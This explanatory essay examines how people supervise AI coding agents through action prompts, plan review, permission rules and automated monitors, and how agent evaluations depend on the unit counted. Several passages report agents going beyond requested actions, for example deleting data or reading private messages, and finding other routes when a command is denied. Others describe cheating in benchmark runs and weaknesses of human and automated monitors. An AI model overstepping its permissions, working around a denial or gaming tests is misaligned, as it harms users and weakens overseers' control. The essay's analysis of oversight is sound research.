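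Many rejections of plans may have nothing to do with safety. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. Developers said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The question was about interruptions, not plans, but a plan is often where a developer can first see that the approach is wrong.

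Requests to approve a plan and requests to approve a single action also show the user different things. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists plans among the most informative things a product can show for approval, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In 31 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined, part of the problem was a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. People might reject more single actions if the prompts explained them better.

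### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic also ran an experiment on single commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to work in a test environment and approve or reject the agent's requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

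The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a language model checks tool calls in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands (937), regardless of session length. The testers caught only six commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

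This is good evidence that people overlook a rare danger in a long series of routine requests. It is weaker evidence about how well people protect their own systems, because the testers had no data of their own at stake. It also can't explain the 39%, because no group in the experiment reviewed plans. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default.

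A catch rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode's check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic said at the time that the check could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

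Other research also suggests that approval becomes a habit. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. But developers who inspected the exact code changes approved some sensitive actions less casually, including destructive commands.

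Reviewing larger units doesn't prevent the habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by agents, each of which could result from many commands. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Some reviewers may have learned which agents deserved their trust, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely. Users who had to approve dozens of plans a day might reject far fewer than 39%.

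### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users rely less on approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's periods of work, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (Anthropic calls such a period a turn, but it runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and can include many model outputs.)

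Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible, but someone who approves each command can reject one without interrupting, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs, with more commands and so more chances to interrupt in each period. If so, the number of interruptions per command might not have risen.

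People interrupted most often to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude itself sorted the reasons into these groups. Such interruptions can improve a long job, but they offer little protection against a command that deletes a table in under a second.

Users can also avoid constant prompts by approving a whole class of actions in advance. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost any code. For example, a user who permits every Python command has also permitted any script that deletes a database.

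*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared advance rules with step-by-step approval. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, for example by reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

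| Method | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 54% |
| Rules set in advance | 40% |

The advance rules did worst largely because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. People who had to review every action approved the same kinds of request only 40% of the time. Selection explains part of that difference, because "never" rules removed some of the requests that stricter participants would have refused. But it can't explain why the group with advance rules blocked less overall. Some people in that group also joined after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

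None of Yan's groups reviewed a plan. The participants who had to approve each action still caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. Seeing only 18 requests, all in plain language, may have helped them, and the actions in the two studies were too different for a direct comparison.

### Experiments with plan review

Some products ask for approval of both plans and actions. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, first shows the user a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before work begins (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). If the agent has to change the plan later, it needs approval again. During the work, the system asks about individual actions only if they might be irreversible. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible, and a language model decides the "maybe" cases. Uploading a file always needs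 approval, scrolling never does, and whether clicking a button needs it depends on the button.

This division makes sense if different faults are visible at different levels. The best experimental evidence comes from *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, supervise and correct each step, do both, or do neither. The table shows how often the agent completed the task correctly.

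| Participant's role | Currency exchange | Trip to Japan | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% | 54% |
| Supervise steps | 0% | 23% | 53% |
| Edit plan | 10% | 3% | 47% |
| Both | 13% | 22% | 56% |

In the currency task, the agent had to make two transactions, but its plan put both in one step. The software turned each step into one action, so one transaction never happened. Supervising the steps didn't help, but a few people split the step in two when they could edit the plan. In the travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervising the steps helped in this task, but editing the plan didn't.

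On average, neither kind of involvement made a statistically reliable difference. Participants also made good plans worse. In a simple alarm-setting task, the agent's original plan was perfect, but success fell from around 92% to 79% when participants could edit it.

In the three tasks with flawed plans, between 79% and 97% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan said they trusted it. This is evidence against the idea that people are naturally careful with plans, although these were paid participants in a simulation, whereas Claude Code's users were planning their own work. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The finding that people trust a plausible plan may be more likely to still hold.

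In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when people reviewed finished work. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged answers from the agent Magentic-UI, using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable.

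Those percentages are based on only about 23 judgements each, and each kind of summary was used with different tasks. In a follow-up study of twelve people, a new design based on the requirements list helped them find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A plan that looks sensible may create the same false confidence, because it describes a process that hasn't been carried out yet.

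### One bet or two

Psychologists and economists have studied whether people choose differently when they consider decisions one at a time rather than together. In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Across a hundred bets, the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is less than one in 2,000.

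People who dislike losses more than they like equal gains may make this pair of choices. Suppose someone weights losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains. One bet then scores

$$\tfrac12(200) - \tfrac12(2.5 \times 100) = -25,$$

so they refuse. Two bets together have a one in four chance of winning $400, a one in two chance of winning $100, and a one in four chance of losing $200:

$$\tfrac14(400) + \tfrac12(100) - \tfrac14(2.5 \times 200) = +25.$$

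They accept the pair because a win in one bet can cancel a loss in the other. If they scored the two bets separately and added the results, they would get −50 and refuse. *Narrow bracketing* is the habit of judging each choice separately when the results will be combined.

Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, found that people sometimes reject a single play of a gamble but accept repeated plays. For example, most people refused to play once when they had an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. When one gamble was singled out from a larger set, people again tended to judge it by itself. Physicians also made different choices when they considered problems case by case than when they considered them more broadly.

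Playing a gamble once and playing it many times are different opportunities, so choosing differently isn't always a mistake. *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* distinguishes this from the more troubling case in which people choose differently about the same series of decisions depending on whether they face them one at a time or in groups.

A pair of choices that Tversky and Kahneman devised in 1981 shows how this can cost money. First, choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. Second, choose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Many people take the sure gain in the first and the gamble in the second. But the opposite pair is better whatever happens:

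| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, risky loss | +$240 | −$760 |
| Risky gain, sure loss | +$250 | −$750 |

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the experiment with real money, and 28% of participants chose the worse combination. In the laboratory, the mistake disappeared when participants saw the combined results. Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that anyone who judges choices separately will make this kind of mistake for some pair of simple bets, unless their attitude to a risk never depends on how much money they already have.

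### Are reviewers like gamblers?

Reviewers who behaved like Samuelson's colleague would reject too many single actions but accept the same actions as part of a plan. Claude Code's users do the reverse, so dislike of losses can't be the main influence on routine approvals. Habit and lack of attention probably matter more there. Narrow bracketing is more likely to affect the few commands that look alarming enough to make someone stop and think.

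The research on gambling also assumes conditions that reviewers don't have. Gamblers in these experiments know the possible results and their probabilities, and each bet is independent of the others. But the effect of an agent's command depends on what the agent has already done and what it will do next, so a reviewer who sees only the command lacks the information to judge it, however well they add up the results. The gains and losses may also fall on different people. If a faster migration benefits the company but its customers lose access to their records, the company's gain doesn't simply cancel the customers' loss.

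Judging actions together can make an overseer more or less cautious. Samuelson's colleague takes more risk when he considers the bets as a group, but grouping can have the opposite effect when the risk is a rare disaster. A reviewer might reasonably approve any single command with a 0.1% chance of doing serious damage, but 200 such commands have an 18% chance of doing serious damage at least once.

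### Judging by the result

A reviewer who waits until the job is finished can see everything the agent did, but also knows how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey showed that knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision. They described medical decisions and gambles to students and varied only the result. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants judged the physician's thinking to be better if the patient survived than if he died, although the physician had known the same facts either way. Results influenced these judgements even though the participants who were asked about it said they shouldn't.

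If the agent deletes the original table early in the migration, it has a 0.6 chance of success, so about six in ten identical runs would succeed. A reviewer who judged by results would approve the deletion in those runs and criticise it in the others, although keeping the original would have been better in all ten. Training on these reviews would also undo the protection gained by approving steps without considering later results.

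Reviewers of agents have a better reason to consider results than Baron and Hershey's participants did, because they often don't know the risks beforehand. If an agent deletes a table during a migration and the migration fails because the copy was incomplete, the failure shows that the agent should have checked the copy. The reviewer needs to ask whether the agent could have known to check when it deleted the table. Recording a judgement of the deletion before revealing the result would help keep the result from influencing that judgement.

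### The deletion in the prompt and in the plan

Suppose the migration agent asks for permission to delete the customer table. The overseer sees an alarming command, and the prompt may not show that the agent has made a copy. In a plan to copy, delete, load and check, the same deletion looks like an ordinary step.

Grouping actions can change a reviewer's verdict. Copying the table raises the chance of success by 0.2, and deleting the original lowers it by 0.1. A reviewer who weights losses 2.5 times would score the deletion alone at −0.25 and reject it, but would score the two actions together at +0.1 and approve them. Judging the deletion alone works better here, because the agent could copy the table and delete the original later. A reviewer could find that alternative by reading the plan closely, since it shows that the agent will delete the table before loading the copy, but might miss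 it by asking only whether the plan gets the job done.

A user who approves a high-level plan "cannot catch a low-level argument error" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026), however closely they read the plan, because the agent hasn't written the command yet. For example, the plan might include "delete the original table", but the agent might later write a command that names a different table or the wrong database.

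| Fault | Visible in the plan? | Visible in the delete prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the original before loading the copy | Yes | Only if the prompt shows the steps around it |
| The command names the wrong table | Usually not | Yes, if the user reads it carefully |
| The copy lacks some of the records | No | No, unless the prompt shows a check of the copy |

Rejecting a command and rejecting a plan also have different effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way forward when a user denies permission. If the user blocks the delete command but leaves the plan unchanged, the agent may try to remove the table by other means. Moving the deletion to the end of the plan removes the agent's reason to delete the table early.

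When a user approves a plan, it can be unclear how much they have agreed to. Someone who accepts "migrate the customer table" may or may not have agreed to delete the original. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its automated check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having already consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

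The check treats a chain of commands as one action and tries to work out what a script will do before it runs, so it should still detect the deletion when the deletion and the loading are combined in one script. A monitor that only compares the database before and after each tool call could miss the deletion, as could a person who sees only the script's name.

In Magentic-UI, the user approves the plan and separately approves irreversible actions, which would give them two chances to catch a mistake in the migration. They could correct the order of steps in the plan, then check the table's name when the agent asks to delete it. They could catch an incomplete copy only if the second prompt also showed how many records the original and the copy each contain.

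## How much does the unit of evaluation change an agent's score?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right in a row, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If an evaluator divides the same agent's work into 200 smaller steps instead, the success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and with 10 larger steps it falls to 90%.

The scores for the database migration, which succeeds half the time, have a similar spread. The table assumes that every unit has to go right, that all units of one kind are equally hard, and that mistakes are independent.

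| Unit | Units per run | Success rate per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 1 | 50% |
| Subgoal | 2 | 71% |
| Turn | 4 | 84% |
| Token | 200 | 99.7% |

A success rate per step therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of steps. Easy steps can inflate the rate too. If the agent gets the deletion wrong but the other three turns right, the migration fails and the agent still scores 75%. If it also runs six harmless checks, it scores 90% for the same failed migration, because it got nine of ten turns right.

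Even when the step count is known, the number of runs that succeed depends on how mistakes are spread across runs. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 100 runs of 100 steps each, and any mistake ruins the run. Its success rate per step is 99%. No run succeeds if each contains one mistake, but 99 succeed if all the mistakes are in the same run. The 37% figure is correct only if mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step.

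### Small gains and long tasks

Under those assumptions, the longest task an agent can finish with probability $s$ depends on its success rate per step, $p$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length by solving $p^H = s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For an even chance of success, rounding up to whole steps, this gives:

| Success rate per step | Task length |
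|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can finish at a given success rate, and going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by about ten. Near 100%, halving the error rate doubles this length. Progress can therefore appear to slow on a benchmark of short tasks when the tasks a model can finish are getting longer as fast as ever.

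Sinha and colleagues then tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. With a constant success rate of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

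The models became less accurate over successive turns, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. To show this, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the earlier answers had no errors, but errors still made them less accurate.

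Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and it undermines the simple arithmetic in two ways. A success rate measured on short tasks will overestimate success on long ones. But a rate averaged over long runs may underestimate how many runs are free of errors, because one mistake makes others more likely, so mistakes cluster in the same runs.

Models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The software had removed their reasoning from earlier turns, which may partly explain this. Adding numbers is also far simpler than what most agents do. The researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They warn that whether a step in such tasks was correct is often a matter of opinion.

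The formula also assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. A benchmark that counts every wrong command as a failed step would give this agent the same score as one that errs equally often and fixes nothing.

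So far, only the way of counting the same behaviour has changed, but dividing the work into larger or smaller portions can change the behaviour too. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed but varied how many the model had to do per turn. No number per turn was best for every model. One model did worse with many small turns, while another did best with very few or very many additions per turn and badly in between. The number chosen could therefore change which model looks better.

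Reasoning models could do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. If errors were independent, these lengths would correspond to success rates of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step, a difference that a test of single additions could hardly have detected.

### Measuring tasks in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, a metric from the research organisation METR that does not count an agent's steps. It measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and the agent passes or fails the task as a whole. An agent that writes one long script and an agent that issues 200 short commands get the same score if both finish.

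METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. In the form that matches the formula METR (2026) gives for its horizons, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta = 1$, the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks of length $h/4$.

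METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon isn't how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update shows that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

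| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | Just under 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

METR enlarged its set of tasks during this period, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The longer horizons are also much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the tests contained few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026.

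The trend is more dependable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, because METR had averaged only the successful ones.

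Human time doesn't measure difficulty uniformly either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

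The time horizon depends on what the evaluator counts as one task, not on how the agent divides its work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its tasks have to be coherent pieces of work that nobody could trivially split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. By this standard, migrating 50 unrelated tables is 50 short tasks, but it may be one long task if the tables refer to each other and have to move in a certain order.

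### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed on about half of its attempts at one-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with an even chance on every run would pass all six on fewer than 2% of tasks.

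The unit of evaluation affects any score that combines several runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, distinguishes the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time, these chances are 98% and 42% for three independent attempts. The calculation applies to each task separately, not to an average over tasks. An agent that averages 50% would pass all three attempts only 12.5% of the time if it had a 50% chance on every task, but at least 33% of the time if it always completed the same third of the tasks.

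Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025), an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, then

$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T}.$$

In this model, the unit of evaluation makes no difference. One 60-minute task is exactly as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row, or as a 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks. The probabilities of success on the parts multiply to the same product however the work is divided, just as the exact advantages discussed earlier add up to the same total however the trainer groups the actions.

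The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was about 0.25, within the margin of error. A possible explanation for the fit is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them ends the attempt.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more general curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task:

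$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T)^k}.$$

When $k = 1$ the rate is constant, and when $k$ is below 1 the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimate of $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. It was around 0.6 for most AI agents and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant rate | AI agents ($k = 0.6$) | People ($k = 0.37$) |
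|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If the failure rate falls during a task, how the work is divided matters again. An agent with a one-hour horizon and $k = 0.6$ has a 50% chance of completing a 60-minute task. It has a 79% chance of completing each 10-minute task, so its chance of completing all of six unrelated 10-minute tasks is only 24%.

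This curve could mean that agents become more careful as they go, but as Ord had pointed out in 2025, it would also appear if the failure rate were constant within each task and some tasks were harder per minute than others. GPT-5 completed many tasks either every time or never, which makes this explanation plausible. Six unrelated tasks give an agent six chances to meet something it can't do, whereas the parts of a single task are more likely to be all within its abilities or all beyond them.

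In practice, the estimates are most uncertain at high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the constant rate implies 99% reliability on tasks of up to about 10 minutes. With $k = 0.6$, the limit is about 37 seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's, although the two fit the data almost equally well. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. A company that wants an agent to migrate customer data with 99% reliability would therefore learn little from the agent's 50% horizon.

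### Grading the path or the result

Software can check the results of most of METR's tasks. For the migration, it would check that all the records are in the new database. An evaluator could instead grade the steps, for example by requiring the agent to copy, load, check and delete, in that order.

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. It says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". For example, an agent that transferred a table from one database to another without making an intermediate file would fail a test that required a separate copying step. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks.

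Checks of results can be too rigid as well. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The model scored 95% after corrections and with less restrictive software. In another test, the model was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

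*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) found a similar bias in tests of web-browsing agents. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks. The benchmarks' fixed rules for checking results tended to count fewer successes than the experts did. Separately from success, the experts also recorded side effects and needless repetition, which a single pass-or-fail score can't show.

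The opposite error is to accept a good result reached in an unacceptable way. The early deletion passes any check of the final database, although customers lost access to their records. Cheating can pass too. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours. So although METR's horizon measure is based entirely on results, METR uses both software and people to search the runs for signs of cheating, and several reviewers examine the suspicious ones before it publishes a horizon.

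Anthropic's guidance includes an example test for a customer-service agent, which checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that it refunded no more than $100. The last two checks exclude unacceptable paths without prescribing a particular one. For the migration, an equivalent rule would require a verified copy before any deletion but let the agent choose how to transfer the data.

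Anthropic also recommends partial credit, since a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit makes the score depend on the unit again, and it can rank failures in the wrong order. Suppose one migration agent copies the table and stops, and another copies it, deletes the original and stops. If each completed turn earns a quarter of the marks, the first scores 25% and the second 50%, even though only the second has made the customers' records unavailable. Basing partial credit on the state of the database instead of the number of completed turns would avoid this.

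### Finding the step that went wrong

A developer can see from a failed result that something went wrong, but not where. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can locate the error. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together to answer difficult questions. For each failure, a model had to name the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive error.

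Three experts spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, supplying the correct answers. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their judgements, and they settled those cases by discussion. The model judges used three methods: reading the whole record at once, reading it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error.

At best, the judges named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On records from Magentic-One, a carefully designed system of five agents, they named the right step in at most 8.77% of cases. The judges included early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, so current models may well do better.

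The gap between the two figures partly reflects the size of the unit. A random guess is right 20% of the time among five agents but 2% of the time among 50 steps, so 14.2% would be the more impressive result relative to guessing. It is still of little use to a developer, who would look in the wrong place six times out of seven. Zhang and colleagues also report scores that count a nearby step as correct, which in effect makes the unit larger.

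The correct answer isn't always clear either. The study calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several errors qualify, it picks the earliest. But the definition also assumes that the agents do everything correctly after the correction. Suppose the migration agent makes a harmless slip while copying the table, then loads the copy into the wrong database. Under this assumption, the migration succeeds once the slip is corrected, so the slip counts as the decisive error. If the agent instead continued as it really did, correcting the slip would change nothing, and the decisive error would be the loading. The experts were supposed to pick the most serious mistakes, so they may have avoided such verdicts in practice. But a judge that followed the written definition could then disagree with them without having misread the run.
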